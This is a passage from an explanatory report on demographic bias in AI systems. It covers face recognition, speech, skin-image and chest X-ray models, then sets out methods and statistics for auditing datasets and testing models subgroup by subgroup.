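Variance is error that depends on which cases happened to be in the training data, so more data reduces it. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error that remains on average over many training sets, often because the model is too simple. Noise is error that no model could avoid with the available inputs, so only additional input variables can reduce it. If the noise differs between two groups, equalising their expected errors requires either more information or a deliberate loss of accuracy.

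### Faces

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to differences in face-analysis accuracy between demographic groups. It tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Face recognition is a different task, in which an algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and treats them as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold. It can make a false match between two people or miss a match between two photographs of one person.

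The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) measured how the algorithms' errors varied by age, sex, and race or country of birth. The study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019).

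The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that one algorithm had a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for White men. It points out that even the highest of these rates is small.

Even small false match rates matter in a search, because the algorithm compares one photograph with everyone in a database. If the false match rate is p and the database holds n people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^n. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses the example of a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which false matches occur only between people of the same sex. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, a search for a woman who is not in the database has an 18% chance of a false match. The chance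 for a man is 0.8%, even though the database holds four times as many men.

Real algorithms can have gaps this large. One that NIST tested falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. All the photographs were good-quality portraits, so poor image quality cannot explain the difference.

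NIST also ran searches against photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database produced a false match. At that threshold, one algorithm's rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, partly because the database held more than three times as many of them, which created more chances for a false match. The ratio is still about 60 after dividing each rate by the number of women from that region in the database. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so a large gap is not inevitable.

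NIST attributes the gaps in false match rates to developers who neither train on diverse faces nor train their algorithms to equalise the rates. In 2022, it reported that false match rates were generally higher for people from East Asia and Africa, but that some algorithms developed in China had higher rates for Europeans, as one would expect if developers train mostly on local faces. This evidence is indirect, since NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes.

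NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces misses largely to a different cause, photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin or photograph a very tall person's face at an angle. Better lighting and camera placement can therefore help where more training data might not. Miss rates also vary less across groups than false match rates do. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that in 2022, the worst group's miss rate was mostly one to two times the geometric mean across groups. For false matches, the same ratio ranged from about 6 to over 300, depending on the algorithm.

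Overall accuracy is now very high. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on NIST's tests, reports that the leading algorithms reliably find a person in a large database if the photographs are clear and not too far apart in time. But *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes the gaps between demographic groups as persistent in NIST's September 2026 results.

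#### Changing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both effects in the algorithm that British police used for searching their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 reference photographs, with roughly equal numbers for each sex and ethnic group.

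| Ethnic group | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the figure for Black women was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At the higher threshold, the algorithm made no false matches in 3,914 searches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches.

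The results suggest that the algorithm generally gives Asian people higher similarity scores, which makes both true and false matches more likely to pass the threshold. A higher threshold for Asian people might therefore bring both rates closer to those of White people. Black people had worse results on both measures, so changing their threshold would reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

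The choice of threshold also depends on what users want. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. A false match in these searches harms someone whose photograph is in the database, not the unknown person in the police image. Officers review every match before acting on it, but the laboratory did not test how well that review corrects the bias.

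The government has since bought another algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), independent tests found settings at which its performance did not vary significantly between groups. That is a clear improvement, although a test with too few people can miss a real difference.

### Speech

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes such gaps mainly to training recordings, which come disproportionately from White speakers of standard American English.

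Training on more recordings can teach a recogniser an unfamiliar pronunciation, but some pronunciations match more than one word. Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "passed" can sound like "pass". Even a recogniser trained on plenty of examples then needs the surrounding words to choose the right spelling. A language model can help by estimating how likely words are to occur together. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) compared recognisers with and without a language model, and its results support using one.

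The language model may have seen little African American English. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. Common quality filters also remove it more often than mainstream American English, so cleaning the data can make the shortage worse.

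*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* cites a word error rate of 52.8% for wav2vec 2.0 on recordings of the dialect, with more errors in utterances that had more dialect features. Meta released that model in 2020, so the figure does not describe the best recognisers of 2026. In the paper's own tests, error rates were higher for younger speakers than for older ones and did not differ significantly by gender. *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes a study of four American dialects that did find a gender difference, with the worst results for women who spoke minority dialects.

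The gaps are not limited to African American English:

- Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones.
- In a study of speakers from the Pacific Northwest, White speakers had the lowest error rates, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English (spoken by members of a Native American nation) and Chicano English.
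- A large test of commercial recognisers found that accuracy was related to the geopolitical standing of a speaker's country of birth, even after the researchers adjusted for linguistic differences.

The last result is consistent with a shortage of training data from less powerful countries, and is hard to explain by the inherent difficulty of some accents. But these studies used different recordings and recognisers, so they cannot show how much of the 2020 gap remains.

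### Skin images

Skin-lesion models score a few points of AUC lower on darker skin, according to combined analyses that *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) cites. The paper also finds a small effect of skin tone in its own tests on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. It examines whether a different mix of diseases explains more of the accuracy that models lose in new clinics than skin tone does.

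Suppose a model detects 90% of melanomas and 60% of rarer skin cancers, whatever the patient's skin tone. If melanomas make up 80% of the cancers in light-skinned patients and 30% in dark-skinned patients, the model will detect 84% of cancers in light-skinned patients and 69% in dark-skinned patients. Training on more pictures of the rarer cancers might close this gap, but more pictures of melanoma on dark skin would not.

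Balanced training data did not solve the problem in an experiment by King (2025). In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, King trained models to distinguish benign from malignant lesions, using the Fitzpatrick scale to sort patients by skin tone. Separate models for types 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 generally did better than one model trained on balanced data from all types. Merging the two lighter groups could make performance worse. This could mean that the same visual sign means different things on different skin, or that a single model lacked the capacity to learn every pattern.

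Newer models can do much better on dark skin, at least in their developers' tests. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their scores on the skin type where each did worst. SkinGPT-R1 scored 41.4%, on the lightest skin type. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, which are more general medical models, scored 28.1% and 9.8%, both on the darkest.

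A model can have a smaller gap between groups, or score better than another model, and still be too inaccurate to use. On a second set of images, SkinGPT-R1's lowest score was 7.1%, compared with 1.4% for LLaVA-Med. The developers describe this as a fivefold improvement, but a model that scores 7.1% is of little use to those patients.

*DermINO* (2025) reports stable performance across all six skin types for another dermatology model. Two competing models also did fairly well on types III and IV, although their developers had not trained them on Asian or darker-skinned populations. Some visual patterns therefore seem to carry over between skin tones. Types III and IV are in the middle of the scale, so the result is weaker evidence about the darkest skin.

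### Chest X-rays

In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if they were female, Black, young or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Underrepresentation in the training data is one possible cause, but diseases can also be more common in some groups than in others. Glocker and colleagues found one racial gap that was mostly due to differences in the test data rather than to the model.

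*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examines X-ray data in which 78.2% of patients were White, 14.7% Asian and 7.1% Black. An enlarged heart appeared in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds ill patients while avoiding false alarms. The performance gap between groups was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race.

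This measure depends on how common a disease is. A model that guessed at random would score about 18.3 points for detecting an enlarged heart in Black patients and 11.5 in White patients, a 6.8-point gap with no difference in skill. The 8.7-point gap alone therefore does not show how much worse the model was for any group. Comparing sensitivity and false alarms at the same threshold would make the difference easier to interpret.

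With general-purpose models, imbalance can also come from the few labelled examples that users put in the prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) varied the demographic mix of these examples when testing models on identifying malignant skin lesions and detecting a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The models picked up each group's disease rate from the prompt. If most of the examples from one group show disease, a model may predict disease more often in that group, even if its training data were balanced.

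Xu and colleagues recommend matching the disease rates in the training examples to those of the patients the model will serve, both overall and within each group. However, the examples still affected performance unequally after the researchers controlled for disease rates.

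## How is a dataset audited before a model is trained?

Auditors check who is in the data, whether the labels mean the same thing for every group, and how much the inputs reveal about a person's group. These checks need only the data and a few small helper models, so developers can find problems before they pay to train the real model. Ceccon and colleagues point out that recent regulation calls for such checks in high-risk fields but does not specify how to do them.

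### Which faults do the most harm?

Ceccon and colleagues compared the possible faults by deliberately making each one worse. They used seven datasets common in fairness research. Five are tables on income, employment, reoffending, local crime rates and loans, and two are collections of medical images. In each dataset, they compared an advantaged group with a disadvantaged one. They used the income data twice, once to compare men with women and once to compare married with unmarried people.

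To create underrepresentation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels, such as a high income or a visible disease, to negative. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the model's sensitivity was for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged group. The last column shows how well a second model could predict a person's group from the other inputs.

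| Dataset and groups | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | AUC for guessing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Income, married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 99% |
| Reoffending, White and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |
| Local crime, White and other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 98% |
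| Employment, White and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
| Loans, over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 79% |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 99.8% |
| Skin images, lighter and darker | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 89% |

Label bias did much more harm than underrepresentation. Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than 3 points, and removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two comparisons, women's incomes and women's X-rays. Flipping 20% of the positive labels widened the gap significantly in four comparisons. The broad pattern was the same with other kinds of model and other measures of fairness.

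One likely reason is that in most of these datasets, similar rules link the inputs to the label in both groups, so a model can learn them from either group. This is less likely to work for speech or faces, where the training data may not include a group's pronunciations or features. The results therefore don't contradict the failures described in the previous section.

Flipped labels tended to widen the gap in sensitivity between groups most where the inputs revealed a person's group, as the formula for inherited error predicts. In the employment data, which reveal little about race, flipped labels lowered sensitivity for both groups, so the gap stayed small. When the researchers deleted the most revealing inputs one at a time, flipped labels widened the gap less.

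The researchers also combined the two faults. With 20% of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that a group can be better off left out when its labels are even slightly biased. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Only one of the six differences was larger than its own standard deviation, and in that comparison, between married and unmarried people, leaving the group out narrowed the gap even without flipped labels. The results are a poor reason to exclude anyone, and the researchers warn against using them to neglect inclusion. The results do support checking a group's labels before collecting more of its records. The researchers also suggest saving scarce, high-quality data about small groups for testing.

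Injected bias is also simpler than real bias. The researchers flipped labels at random among people with a positive label, while real errors may depend on a person's symptoms, clinic or neighbourhood. Their "unbiased" test data had no injected bias but may still have been biased. The reoffending labels, for example, may already have reflected uneven policing.

### Can a few numbers summarise the problem?

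Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a short summary with one measure for each fault. It measures underrepresentation as the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share, and proxy features by the AUC for predicting a person's group, as in the table above.

The measure for label bias is called the separation difference. The auditor trains a model on the recorded labels and checks how well its scores separate positive from negative cases. With A as the advantaged group and B as the disadvantaged one, the measure is

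SD = ½ × [(AUC_A − AUC_B) + (AUC_AB − AUC_BA)]

AUC_A and AUC_B measure how well the model separates positive from negative cases within each group. AUC_AB is the chance that a positive case from A scores higher than a negative case from B, and AUC_BA is the same measure with the groups swapped. A high SD means the model separates cases less well in Group B, which can happen if many of that group's labels are wrong.

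When the researchers injected faults into the data, each measure responded mainly to the fault it was meant to detect, except the separation difference in the reoffending data, which barely rose as they flipped more labels. An auditor can calculate all three measures without a clean set of test labels, which makes the profile easy to use. Ceccon and colleagues describe the profile as a prototype and give no thresholds for how much bias is too much.

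The separation difference can also miss label bias completely. Suppose a model predicts spending perfectly, as in the example at the start of this report, and the positive label means spending above $6,000. Every AUC is 100% and the separation difference is zero, even though Group B patients have to be sicker to get the label. The measure detects errors that make labels harder to predict, so it misses labels that consistently understate how sick Group B patients are. An auditor needs evidence from outside the labels to find this bias.

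### Step 1: Find out where the data and labels came from

An audit can start with the dataset's documentation, if there is any. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and what it should and should not be used for.

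In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer several questions that can expose a proxy target, including whether the data were observed directly, reported by the subjects, or inferred from other data, and how the creators checked the result. A datasheet for the hospital software's training data would have had to describe the target as medical spending, so a buyer could have asked whether spending was a fair measure of illness.

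Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers because answering is meant to make people think. They caution that a datasheet does not prove that a label measures what its users believe it measures (construct validity), although the answers may reveal that the label does not.

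The STANDING Together recommendations cover health data in more detail. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the final 29, of which 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Creators should explain who chose the labels and how they produced them, and highlight labels with a high risk of bias, such as those that depend on someone's discretion or stand in for something else. The explanatory text gives health care costs as an example of a stand-in for need. Creators should also report instruments that may work differently across groups, such as pulse oximeters.

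Few health datasets seem to have documentation of this kind. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, looked for completed documents in five well-known formats by searching GitHub and papers that cite the formats. They found 176 datasheets, of which 11 described health datasets, and only seven health documents in the other four formats combined. Their search would have missed documents that companies keep private. The numbers are probably low partly because documentation takes a lot of work. The team needed more than 15 people over two months to document its own diabetes dataset.

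Even when completed, these forms may not reveal a biased label. Heinke and colleagues broke the STANDING Together recommendations into 51 pieces of information and found that the best of the five templates covered 29. None covered bias that labelling might have introduced, so an auditor has to ask about it separately and should treat a missing answer as a risk.

### Step 2: Compare the data with the people the model will serve

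The auditor next compares each group's share of the data with its share of the intended users. The representation measure in the Data Bias Profile can't do this alone because it only compares groups within the dataset. In the employment dataset, 89% of people are White and 11% are not, a difference of 0.78. That would be a warning sign for a tool meant for a city where half the residents are White, but not for a city where 89% are.

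Alderman and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance which groups might be at risk, using earlier research and the experience of people in those groups. They also suggest looking at combinations of groups, such as young women, because a dataset can have enough women and enough young people but very few young women.

A group's number of cases matters as well as its share of the dataset. Suppose Group B makes up 30% of a hospital's patients but 12% of a dataset of 10,000 people. If 5% of those 1,200 people have the disease, the model has only 60 examples of it from Group B, and perhaps a handful from any smaller group within it.

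The auditor should also find out why a group is missing. A dataset from large city hospitals leaves out many rural patients, and one from a clinical trial leaves out everyone who did not qualify. A group can also seem to be missing because the dataset's creators merged it into "other" or recorded many of its members as "unknown".

### Step 3: Check the labels against a better measure

An auditor can get the most direct evidence of label bias by taking a random sample from each group, measuring the true outcome as well as possible, and comparing the results with the labels. The better measure may be too expensive to use for the whole dataset, but a few hundred people can be enough.

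Suppose a hospital wants to find people with a serious illness and labels a patient "high need" if their spending passes a certain level. An auditor arranges full medical examinations for 500 people from each group, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and labelled high need | 80 | 75 |
| Ill but not labelled | 20 | 75 |
| Healthy but labelled high need | 20 | 25 |
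| Healthy and not labelled | 380 | 325 |
| Share labelled high need | 20% | 20% |
| Share truly ill | 20% | 30% |
| Share of ill people labelled | 80% | 50% |

The examinations show that illness is one and a half times as common in Group B as in Group A. The labels alone don't reveal this difference, because 20% of each group is labeled "high need". The label misses half of the ill people in Group B, compared with a fifth in Group A.

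The gap of 30 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had examined only 50 people from each group and found the same proportions, the interval would run from about −5 to 65 points. That interval includes zero, so the audit would have missed a serious problem because its sample was too small.

The choice of whom to examine matters just as much. The serious errors are among the people without the "high need" label, of whom 5% are ill in Group A and 19% in Group B. An auditor who examined only the people with the label, to save money, would miss these errors and find only a small difference, because the label is correct for 80% of those people in Group A and 75% in Group B. Existing test results can mislead in a similar way, because doctors choose whom to test, as they did in the oximeter studies.

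If the target is a number, such as spending in dollars, the auditor can compare the groups' averages on the better measure at each level of the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

The better measure also must not have the fault the auditor is checking for. A second finger oximeter would probably repeat the first one's errors, so the auditor would need arterial blood samples.

### Step 4: Look for disagreement and gaps in the labels

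When people assign the labels, the auditor can ask two of them to label the same cases independently. Suppose they disagree on 10% of cases from Group A and 30% from Group B. If each person makes mistakes at the same rate e, and the mistakes are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

This gives an error rate of about 5% for Group A and 18% for Group B. The labels for Group B are much less reliable, and the auditor should find out why. The images may be of lower quality, or the labellers may have less experience with that group. For language data, Gebru and colleagues note that recording the labellers' native language and social background can help.

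Comparing two raters' labels can reveal unreliable ones, but it can't establish that the labels are fair, because the raters may share a prejudice. If both mark down good answers written in African American English, they will agree with each other and both be wrong.

Auditors also need to compare how often labels are missing in each group. Suppose 5% of Group A and 25% of Group B have no label, and 20% of the labelled people in each group are ill. The true rate of illness could be anywhere from 19% to 24% in Group A and from 15% to 40% in Group B, depending on how many of the unlabelled people are ill. Developers who delete the unlabelled records would see 20% in both groups and might not notice that the rate for Group B is much less certain.

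### Step 5: Find out what the inputs reveal

The last step is to train a classifier to predict each person's group from the inputs, as Ceccon and colleagues did. A high AUC means a model could reproduce any group-specific bias in the labels.

Inputs can reveal more than group membership. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A model could learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer, which researchers call a shortcut, and then fail on a patient's smartphone photograph.

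Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, a method for finding possible shortcuts in a dataset before training. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) apply it to any recorded attribute, including a patient's sex, the clinic or the year of an image. They score each attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer it from the inputs. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

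Utility is based on mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose half the images in a dataset show cancer, which gives an uncertainty of 1 bit. Two clinics supplied equal numbers of images, and cancer appears in 80% of one clinic's images and 20% of the other's. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If half of each clinic's images showed cancer, the mutual information would be zero. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories, so its scores are on a different scale.

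To measure detectability, the researchers train a model to predict the attribute from the inputs. They repeat the training, holding back a different part of the data each time, until they have a prediction for every record. They then calculate the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. A disease can also reveal an attribute. If cancer is more common in older people, a network might predict a patient's age by detecting the cancer. For images, the researchers therefore train separate predictors on the malignant and benign cases.

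They tested the method on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions were the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could detect them even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these shortcuts. If different groups attend different clinics, such shortcuts can also create a gap between groups.

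The zero for skin colour means that skin colour gives almost no information about whether a lesion in this collection is malignant. A model could still work less well on either dark or light skin if the collection has too few images of it, which G-AUDIT does not measure.

The researchers also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes, which experts had labelled for language that might stigmatise a patient. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can itself be a proxy feature. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently.

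To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the data, trained models on it, and then reversed the mark's relationship with the label in the test data. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest skin image attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst-case estimate, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a complete reversal is unlikely in practice. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the screening for images, provides some evidence that it works. In tests with hundreds of trained models, the screening reliably found almost invisible artefacts.

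A real symptom can get a high G-AUDIT score because it is both useful and detectable, so Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts to separate symptoms from shortcuts. The method also assumes the labels are correct. In the invented examination results from step 3, 20% of each group had a "high need" label, so group membership does not help predict the label and has zero utility. G-AUDIT would therefore rank group membership as harmless, even though the label misses half the ill people in Group B.

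### What if there is no better measure?

Without a better measure, an auditor often can't tell label bias from a real difference between groups. The share of people with a positive label depends on three unknown quantities:

share labelled = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of people who are truly ill, s is the share of ill people who get the label, and f is the share of healthy people who get it by mistake. In the step 3 example, Group A has p = 20%, s = 80% and f = 5%, while Group B has p = 30%, s = 50% and f = 7%. About 20% of people in each group get the label, so an auditor who sees only the labels can't tell that p, s and f differ between the groups.

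One partial solution is to compare several imperfect measures, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with diagnoses and blood tests. Ceccon and colleagues also recommend that developers look for more than one possible target. The comparison works best when the measures have different weaknesses. Spending, prescriptions and diagnoses all understate the illness of someone who can't get to a doctor, so agreement among those three would be weak evidence that they are accurate.

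Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose another way to compare possible targets, called AEquity, which estimates how many records a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. They applied it to equal numbers of Black and White patients, 1,024 in total. The estimates for Black and White high-risk patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when high risk was defined by total costs, but did not differ significantly when it was defined by chronic conditions. This suggests the chronic conditions label selected more similar patients from the two groups.

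The result agrees with the original hospital study, but the researchers already knew which target was better. In a new case, a difference between groups could also arise because they have different illnesses. A small difference does not prove that a label is right either, since the label could miss the same illnesses in both groups. Gulamali and colleagues' method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to investigate first, but it does not replace measuring the true outcome.

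Sometimes no better measure exists and someone has to create one, as the IRS does with its random audits. An employer could hire a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see how they perform. Until someone collects such evidence, an auditor can only report that nobody has tested the label.

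## How is a model tested subgroup by subgroup?

A tester runs the finished model on cases with recorded outcomes, then compares its errors across groups. A dataset audit can't replace this step, because two models trained on the same data can make different errors. The tester should make most decisions before the test, because choosing the groups and the measure after seeing the results can make almost any model look fair or unfair. Even a well-planned test will miss label bias if it scores the model against the biased target the model was trained on.

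### Planning the test

The tester first chooses groups based on a hypothesis about whom the model might harm and why. Someone who suspects unequal access to care, for example, might group patients by income or distance from a clinic as well as by race.

The tester next chooses which error to measure, based on the decision the model informs. A cancer screening tool does the most harm when it misses a cancer, so the tester should compare sensitivity across subgroups. In a police face search, the main danger is a false match. If doctors read a score as a probability, calibration matters most.

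When a condition is more common in one group, an imperfect model can't be calibrated in both groups and also have the same miss rate and false alarm rate in each. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this conflict with rain forecasts for two cities. A forecast made a year in advance gives City A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days, and City B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in City A and two in City B, so both forecasts are calibrated. But if people treat anything above 50% as a forecast of rain, the forecast is wrong about every dry day in City A and none in City B.

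The tester also has to set the operating threshold, the score at which users will act. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so two groups can have the same AUC but different sensitivities at the threshold a hospital uses. In the British police test described earlier, the false matches at a threshold of 0.8 disappeared at 0.9.

Each group's result needs a confidence interval, and so does the difference between groups. Suppose a model flags 92 of 100 ill people in Group A and 81 of 100 in Group B. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 20 points. It excludes zero, so there is fairly good evidence of a real gap, even though the groups' separate 95% intervals (about 87–97% and 73–89%) overlap.

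Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a model works equally well for everyone and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap must be significant at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it can miss real gaps.

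The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the gaps a tester reports. Each gap has a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the groups were really equal. With m comparisons, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and reports every gap up to that rank. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, it reports three gaps, while the Bonferroni correction reports only one.

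### How many people does a test need?

To compare sensitivity in two groups, a tester can estimate the number of ill people needed in each group from

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For sensitivities of 90% and 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

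Most people in a test don't have the condition, so the total is much larger. The table assumes that 5% of people in each group have it and that Group B makes up 5% of patients.

| Sensitivity in Groups A and B | Ill people per group | All people per group | Patients needed to find that many from Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 3,900 | 78,000 |
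| 90% and 85% | 682 | 13,600 | 273,000 |

These figures assume equal numbers from both groups. A random sample of patients would contain 19 times as many people from Group A, making the estimate for that group very precise. About 129 ill people from Group B would then be enough to detect the 10-point gap, and the total would fall to about 52,000. Correcting for 20 comparisons would raise the 196 to about 374.

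A tester can save work by starting from confirmed cases, since sensitivity is measured only on people who are ill. A disease register might supply 196 cases without the need to examine 3,900 people. But diagnosed people may have more obvious symptoms than those whom doctors missed, so the test could overstate the model's sensitivity. False alarm rates are easier to compare, because a sample of 3,900 includes about 3,700 healthy people.

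Failing to find a gap doesn't prove that the groups are equal. To show that they are close, a tester can set a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall inside it. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, the tester needs about 760 ill people per group for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

### Estimating results for very small groups

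Even a large test set can contain tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used test sets of 5,000 patients with diabetes. One had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Sex, age and race together defined 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Testers often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide harm to the people in them.

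One solution is to borrow strength, which means using results from the other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. A common formula is

estimate = average + w × (group's own result − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

τ² measures how much the groups really differ, and σ²/n is the variance due to chance in a group of n people. Suppose average sensitivity is 80%, and the groups' true sensitivities typically differ from it by about 5 points. If a model flags five of the ten ill people in a small group, the raw figure is 50%, but w is 0.14, so the estimate is 76%. If it flags 200 of 400, the raw figure is still 50%, but w is 0.86, so the estimate is 54%.

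Herlihy and colleagues developed a version that also uses relationships between groups. An estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on results for women, Hispanic patients and older patients, as well as on clinical facts such as earlier hospital visits. They tested the method by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drawing repeated samples of 5,000, and comparing the estimates with the true figures. Their method and two older ones based on similar formulas were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The new method's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

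Medical researchers use related methods to estimate how well a drug works in different groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that these methods can predict results better than standard estimates do.

Borrowing strength can also hide a group that really is unusual. If the model's true sensitivity in the group of ten were 50%, the estimate of 76% would be badly wrong, so testers should also publish the raw counts. No formula can make up for too little data. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates among their 32 groups, but because the intervals were so wide, the researchers attributed this to the sample size and did not conclude that the model worked equally well for everyone.

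### When men, women and each race pass but a combination fails

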